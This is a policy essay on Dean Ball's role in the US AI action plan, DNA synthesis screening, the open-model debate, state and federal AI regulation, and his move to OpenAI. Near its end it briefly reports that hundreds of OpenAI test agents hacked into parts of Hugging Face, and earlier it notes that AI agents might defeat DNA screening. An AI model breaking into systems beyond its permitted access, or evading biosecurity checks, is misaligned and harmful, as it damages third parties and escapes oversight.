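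The bills have unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, alongside leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) names the think tank's scholars among the organisers. This connects FAI to the cause, though not necessarily Ball, who rejoined the think tank after leaving the White House. The DNA companies' support is more telling than the AI companies' because the rules would apply to the DNA companies' own business, while the AI companies would be little affected.

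The plan also aimed to have allies adopt screening, and American rules could have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep access to the American market, even without a treaty. That incentive would be stronger if the rules covered every American buyer.

### The case for open models and what the government did

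The plan gives four reasons for supporting open models. Startups can adapt them without depending on a company that controls a closed model. Businesses and government agencies can run them on their own computers when their data is too sensitive to send to an outside company. Academics need access to a model's weights, and often its training data, to run rigorous experiments. Open models could also become the standard in some areas of business and research worldwide, which would increase American influence abroad. Kratsios made a related argument to Asian and Pacific governments in 2025, linking open models to sovereignty, privacy and the freedom to customise.

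The plan calls the decision to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer" and gives the government the job of creating a supportive environment. Most of the recommended actions concern access to computing power. Getting a lot of it often requires a long contract with one of the largest cloud providers, which many startups and most academics can't afford. The plan proposes a financial market like those for commodities, with spot sales for immediate use and forward contracts that fix a price for later delivery. A startup could then buy three weeks of computing for a single training run, or secure a price now for the following spring.

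The Wilson Center found that the federal government has not created such a market. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements on platforms for financing computing infrastructure as an asset for investors. These might make it easier to pay for new data centres, but would not by themselves let a university buy a few weeks of computing time.

The National AI Research Resource has done better. The National Science Foundation uses this programme to give researchers access to computing power, data, models and software supplied by agencies and companies. It has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organisations. The plan describes the programme as an existing pilot, so some of these teams presumably got support before the plan was published in July 2025. The plan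 also asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, to bring people together to help small and medium-sized firms adopt open models. The Wilson Center's account of the first year does not mention any such effort.

By mid-2026, none of this had put the United States ahead in open models. The strongest was probably China's GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. The plan's actions were unlikely to change that quickly, because they made open models easier to study, adapt and use but gave leading American companies no particular incentive to release their best models openly.

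### Open release and biological risk

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the developer's safeguards. A developer who discovers after release that a model gives good advice on making a pathogen can therefore do very little about it. Yet the plan sets no safety test for open release, and its objectives on biosecurity and open models do not refer to each other.

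The best defence of this arrangement is that DNA screening works whichever model a person has used. A supplier can stop a dangerous order from someone who consulted a closed American model, a downloaded Chinese one or a textbook. A test for American developers would not cover Chinese open models, which included the strongest available. Screening can also improve, because NIST can update its list of dangerous sequences as new threats appear. IFP supports part of this argument by calling synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene, though that doesn't mean developers can safely skip tests.

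The plan's mixture of free model release and stricter DNA checks is consistent with Ball's earlier writing. He had opposed SB 1047 and other top-down controls on models, but he took biological danger seriously enough to want automated laboratories to start with materials science. These views don't show how he would weigh a specific open model that turned out to be dangerous.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds nearly the opposite view. According to the Wilson Center, he has repeatedly described open models as inherently unsafe, and Nvidia and other American companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in response. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips used to run open ones.

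Biosecurity specialists have less of a commercial interest, and many doubt that screening can provide so much protection. Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls it critical but "not the only guardrail we should rely on". She recommends several layers of protection, including managed access, in which developers give sensitive tools only to users they have checked. That is impossible with a model anyone can download. Gronvall also considers screening one tool among many, but she wants to add vaccines and better-prepared hospitals, which would also help against natural outbreaks and don't require limits on open models.

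AI may also weaken the screening itself. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that systems based on lists of known threats will probably miss some AI-generated agents over time. Some of the strongest supporters of screening have also become more cautious. The funder Sentinel Bio helped produce the IFP strategy. Five months after the strategy appeared, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) reported in Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new ways of assembling genomes from short fragments had made gene-length screening insufficient on its own. They added that AI agents might defeat many current screening methods unless developers patched them. They remain optimistic about screening but are prepared to give it lower priority if it stops working well enough.

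Screening is still worthwhile despite these doubts, because it covers users of every model, including foreign ones that no American test would reach, and the plan was right to ask for enforcement. But the doubts weaken the case for releasing powerful open models without any test, because that case depends on a reliable check later. Transformer argues that screening is not on course to be effective before high-risk models are widely available. The timetable supports this worry, since more than two years will have passed between the plan's encouragement of open models and the full enforcement of the new DNA rules, and private buyers will still be exempt unless Congress acts. A test before release could at least reveal a serious biological risk while the developer could still keep the weights private.

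## Ball's departure, the plan's implementation and his later work

Ball left the government before agencies began most of this work. His last day at OSTP was 11 August 2025, nineteen days after the plan came out, and he explained that day why he was leaving in *Know Thyself*, published in Hyperdimensional.

### Why he left

His main reason was that he doubted he was the best person to run the plan's day-to-day implementation, though he had felt no such doubt about drafting it. On the same day he told Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that people in the White House have to be honest with themselves about what they are good at. He also thought he could do more for the plan from outside, since under it private companies would lead the development of American AI and much of its governance. He missed writing for the public and hearing its criticism, and he and his wife were expecting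 their first child.

A few weeks later he told Statecraft that the White House was a bad place to develop new policy ideas. Outside government he could post a half-formed proposal, let readers criticize it and change his mind. The nearest official equivalent is a formal request for public comment. Senior staff also want answers immediately, and he estimated that the chief of staff planned about ten days ahead. His September essay *What It's Like to Work at the White House* (2025) compared the place to a solar system in which the heat rises closer to the president. A staffer's day could change without warning if the president took an interest in something.

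Ball wrote that he had no policy disagreement with the administration and that nobody had pushed him out. Departing officials often say this whether or not it is true, but Ball also behaved like someone who had left on good terms. He praised the administration's management at length to Statecraft, and his disagreements were mild. For instance, he thought there was a reasonable case for allowing some AI chip exports to China, but he wanted the government to set a clear rule for how good the chips could be and how many China could buy. He published much sharper criticism in June 2026, but it concerned things the administration did after he left.

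### Whether he should have stayed

Statecraft's host wasn't fully persuaded. The plan calls for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work, and people disagree about how secure they should be and who should check. He suggested that having Ball in government would help with this.

Ball agreed that someone in the White House could push such a project through. But some of the plan's recommendations were vague because he had not had time to work them out, and he thought he could do that better elsewhere. He also thought implementation took different skills. For example, the plan asks intelligence agencies to monitor China's leading AI developers. Knowing how language models work does not help much in getting an agency to do this. It takes people the agency already trusts, and Ball had barely worked with the intelligence agencies. He said OSTP already had staff who were good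 at this kind of work, though it would need more of them.

Ball's own account of how government works strengthens the objection. He said the provisions agencies carry out are the ones with deadlines or, better still, a date when the president or a cabinet secretary will come to see the result. Few of the plan's recommendations have either, so someone who stayed in government would have to press agencies to act.

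The Wilson Center's audit, dated 27 August 2026, gives a rough idea of how the plan progressed after Ball left. Of the 103 recommendations, the administration had completed a public output for 7, partly implemented 54 and was working on another 9. The auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public evidence.

So most of the plan was under way a year after Ball left, but the audit mostly measures activity. Its evidence is largely guidance, requests for information, calls for proposals, task forces and site selections, and by this measure an agency can complete a recommendation by issuing the right document. A small administrative task also counts as much as a major construction programme. Not everything that agencies did on the plan's subjects can be credited to it, since the Energy Department had identified 16 possible data centre sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came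 out.

The 33 unverified recommendations are not necessarily failures, because some of the work may be secret. An outside auditor could not confirm the monitoring of Chinese developers, for example.

In several areas the audit found plenty of preparation but few results:

| Area | What agencies had done by August 2026 | What the audit did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Admitted two projects to a fast-track permitting scheme and chosen four Energy Department sites for a first round | A completed data centre, or proof of shorter permitting times |
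| Electricity grid | Offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades and ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users | New transmission capacity or faster connections |
| AI exports | Received 78 applications for the export programme | A publicly named priority package, or financing for one |
| Workforce | Published an AI literacy framework, opened an apprenticeship portal and announced about $50 million in retraining grants | Much evidence that workers had received training |
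| Federal purchasing | Negotiated access to commercial AI systems | Much evidence of better purchasing across government |

Agencies can write guidance with their existing staff and powers, but to build something they need utilities, companies or foreign governments to cooperate, and they may need money from Congress. Ball had deliberately limited the plan to actions that agencies could take with existing powers and budgets, so it favoured paperwork from the start. A year is also a short time to build a data centre or a power line.

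An adviser at OSTP could not have done much about those obstacles. Ball might have made more difference to OSTP's own tasks, such as the overdue DNA screening policy and the missing data-sharing scheme, but both required getting agencies and companies to agree, which he thought others did better. His reply to Statecraft is therefore fairly convincing, though nobody can know what he would have achieved if he had stayed.

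The host's own example also supports Ball, since other people took early steps on it without him. By August 2026 NIST had published an initial draft on security threats to AI data centres, with basic recommendations, and the president had directed agencies in a memorandum to produce a roadmap for high-security computing.

### The fight over state AI laws

The administration went well beyond the plan on state AI laws. The plan argued that federal AI money should not go to states with burdensome AI rules, but that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that don't unduly restrict innovation. It asked the White House budget office to work with agencies so that they would consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary grants. It did not define "burdensome" or "prudent", so whoever applied the clause had wide discretion.

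In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a process for identifying state AI policies that the administration might challenge and linked that process to federal grants. The next month the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The plan had suggested withholding money from states but had not recommended suing them.

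In March 2026 the White House also proposed that Congress set a national AI standard that would override (pre-empt) some state laws, while leaving states their powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and public services. Congress had already rejected two attempts at pre-emption, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*.

Ball had supported federal pre-emption since 2024, and he still did after joining the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), where he was to work on AI policy and new models of governance, according to its *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025). But he was more selective about which state laws he considered harmful. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, published ten days after he left the White House, he examined the popular claim that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. He wrote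 that the number was accurate but misleading, because most of the bills were harmless and only several dozen would really regulate AI.

He was most alarmed by new laws in Nevada and Illinois on AI and mental health. The Illinois law bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve a person's mental health. Ball imagined a user telling a chatbot they felt lonely and asking for help with their mood. He could not see how a company could comply, and he thought the law mainly benefited licensed therapists who wanted protection from competition. He was also scathing about Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which lawmakers in nearly 20 other states had used as a template.

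He viewed two bills on frontier AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, much more favorably. As they stood in August 2025, both required the largest developers to publish a protocol for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. SB 53 defined catastrophic risks as single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also protected whistleblowers and, after 2030, required an annual outside audit of whether each company was following its protocol.

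Ball liked that the companies would write their own protocols without needing government approval, and that the law would simply hold them to what they had published. He also approved of applying the rules only to large developers, an approach he had defended with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). But he worried that later legislatures could easily make the rules more prescriptive, and he expected the audits to turn into box-checking. He also wondered whether rules designed for purely digital systems would suit companies that make robots.

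Overall, Ball thought the two bills deserved applause. But according to the Institute for Family Studies, the administration has cited both the Colorado law and one of these bills, New York's RAISE Act, as examples of "woke" state laws that justify a federal override. Ball agreed about the Colorado law, but by his account the RAISE Act is a good candidate for the kind of prudent law that the plan had promised to leave alone.

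In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ball said that he shared some of the worries about where AI might lead, and that technological revolutions had not always gone well for people. He feared that regulation would lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the outcome society wanted to avoid. These views make his support for disclosure easier to understand. A duty to publish carries less risk of lock-in than a technical standard, because companies can change their methods as they learn and outsiders can see what they changed.

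### Federal limits on frontier models

By June 2026 Ball's main complaint was about the federal government. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* he argued that Trump's new executive order on advanced AI, which supposedly set up voluntary testing, had really created a licensing system. He pointed to two cases. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. (By the Wilson Center's account, the export restriction on Fable covered only foreigners.)

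Ball objected to how opaque these decisions were and how much control they gave the government. A company that does not know the standard for release cannot prepare to meet it, and the public cannot tell whether officials are treating competitors equally. He wanted AI companies to publish safety frameworks and independent bodies to audit them. The auditors would examine the company as a whole, including how it supervises the use of AI to build better AI, instead of approving models one at a time.

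A company that writes its own framework can set itself an easy standard and pass. Ball acknowledged this circularity and expected standards to converge with experience. That may take years, and the box-checking he had worried about in SB 53 could set in first. Unlike export controls, his proposal also offers no quick way to stop a dangerous release. Still, outsiders could read a published framework and judge whether it was too weak, which they could not do with the government's unpublished criteria.

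The argument is consistent with what Ball had written since 2024, but he now had an interest in the matter. Eight days before FAI republished the essay, he had announced that he was joining OpenAI, whose new model was one of his two examples. He opened the essay by saying that it did not represent OpenAI's views.

### The move to OpenAI

Ball started at OpenAI on 6 July 2026 as head of a small new team called Strategic Futures. In *That Untravell'd World*, published in Hyperdimensional, he described its remit as catastrophic risk, the labour market, AI systems that improve themselves, and relations between AI companies and governments. The team drafts proposals for legislation, advises on how OpenAI governs itself, and reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon told Axios that he and Ball would not always agree, which he considered a good thing (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's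 heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

When he left the White House, Ball had described himself as a writer rather than a manager or executive, and said he wanted to work independently and in public. But less than a year later he took an executive job at one of the companies he wrote about. He said that frontier companies would make, or at least shape, some of the most important decisions about AI governance, and that he could not make his ideas about those decisions concrete from outside. He had already believed in August 2025 that much of AI governance would come from the private sector, so he had changed his mind mainly about where he could be useful.

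He remains a nonresident senior fellow at FAI and kept his newsletter and his book, which is due from Penguin Press in 2027. He says his writing does not need approval from anyone at OpenAI, and that he would have refused the job without that guarantee. The guarantee has exceptions for lawsuits, unreleased products and confidential plans. He expected few stark disagreements with the company's leaders because he thinks he and they share many goals.

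The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile from a progressive group that tracks corporate influence on government, is much more suspicious. It notes that Ball has repeatedly supported federal pre-emption, one of OpenAI's main lobbying priorities, and that he and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047. It reports that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and paid outside firms another $660,000. It also lists FAI's many links to the administration. Kratsios once sat on FAI's board, and FAI's former director of AI policy is now a senior adviser at CAISI.

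These links are relevant, but they do not show that Ball did OpenAI any favours. He held his views on SB 1047 and pre-emption two years before the company hired him, and nearly eleven months passed between his two jobs. The profile also omits his praise for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A more plausible worry is that OpenAI hired him partly because his views suited it, and that his standing as a former White House official and independent writer now makes its policy proposals more persuasive. His guarantee of editorial freedom does not address this worry, because OpenAI would have no need to censor him if he already agreed with it.

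According to the profile, Ball also advises METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports outside auditing. Organisations like these would probably gain influence if governments or companies adopted the audits he recommends in his June essay.

### His public positions since

In October 2026 Ball gave a lecture at Harvard, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published a version of it the following month as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), again with a note that the views were his own. The title refers to a belief, common in the AI industry, that machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments. Ball said he despised this belief. He wanted people to use AI to extend their own abilities, and complained that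 the industry had no positive vision of future institutions.

His evidence was that people who hold this belief have overestimated the speed of change. He said that if someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is a fair point about timing, but it doesn't show whether humans will stay in charge once AI systems become much more capable. Ball accepted that he could be wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those run by people.

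He was more pessimistic about the near future. AI systems were finding serious flaws in the software that runs the internet, and in July, the month he joined OpenAI, hundreds of the company's test agents had hacked into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face. Ball expected such incidents to become faster and more severe, and he expected governments to create much of frontier AI policy during a crisis. Officials will then have little time to develop new ideas, as he had found in the White House, and will probably use existing proposals.
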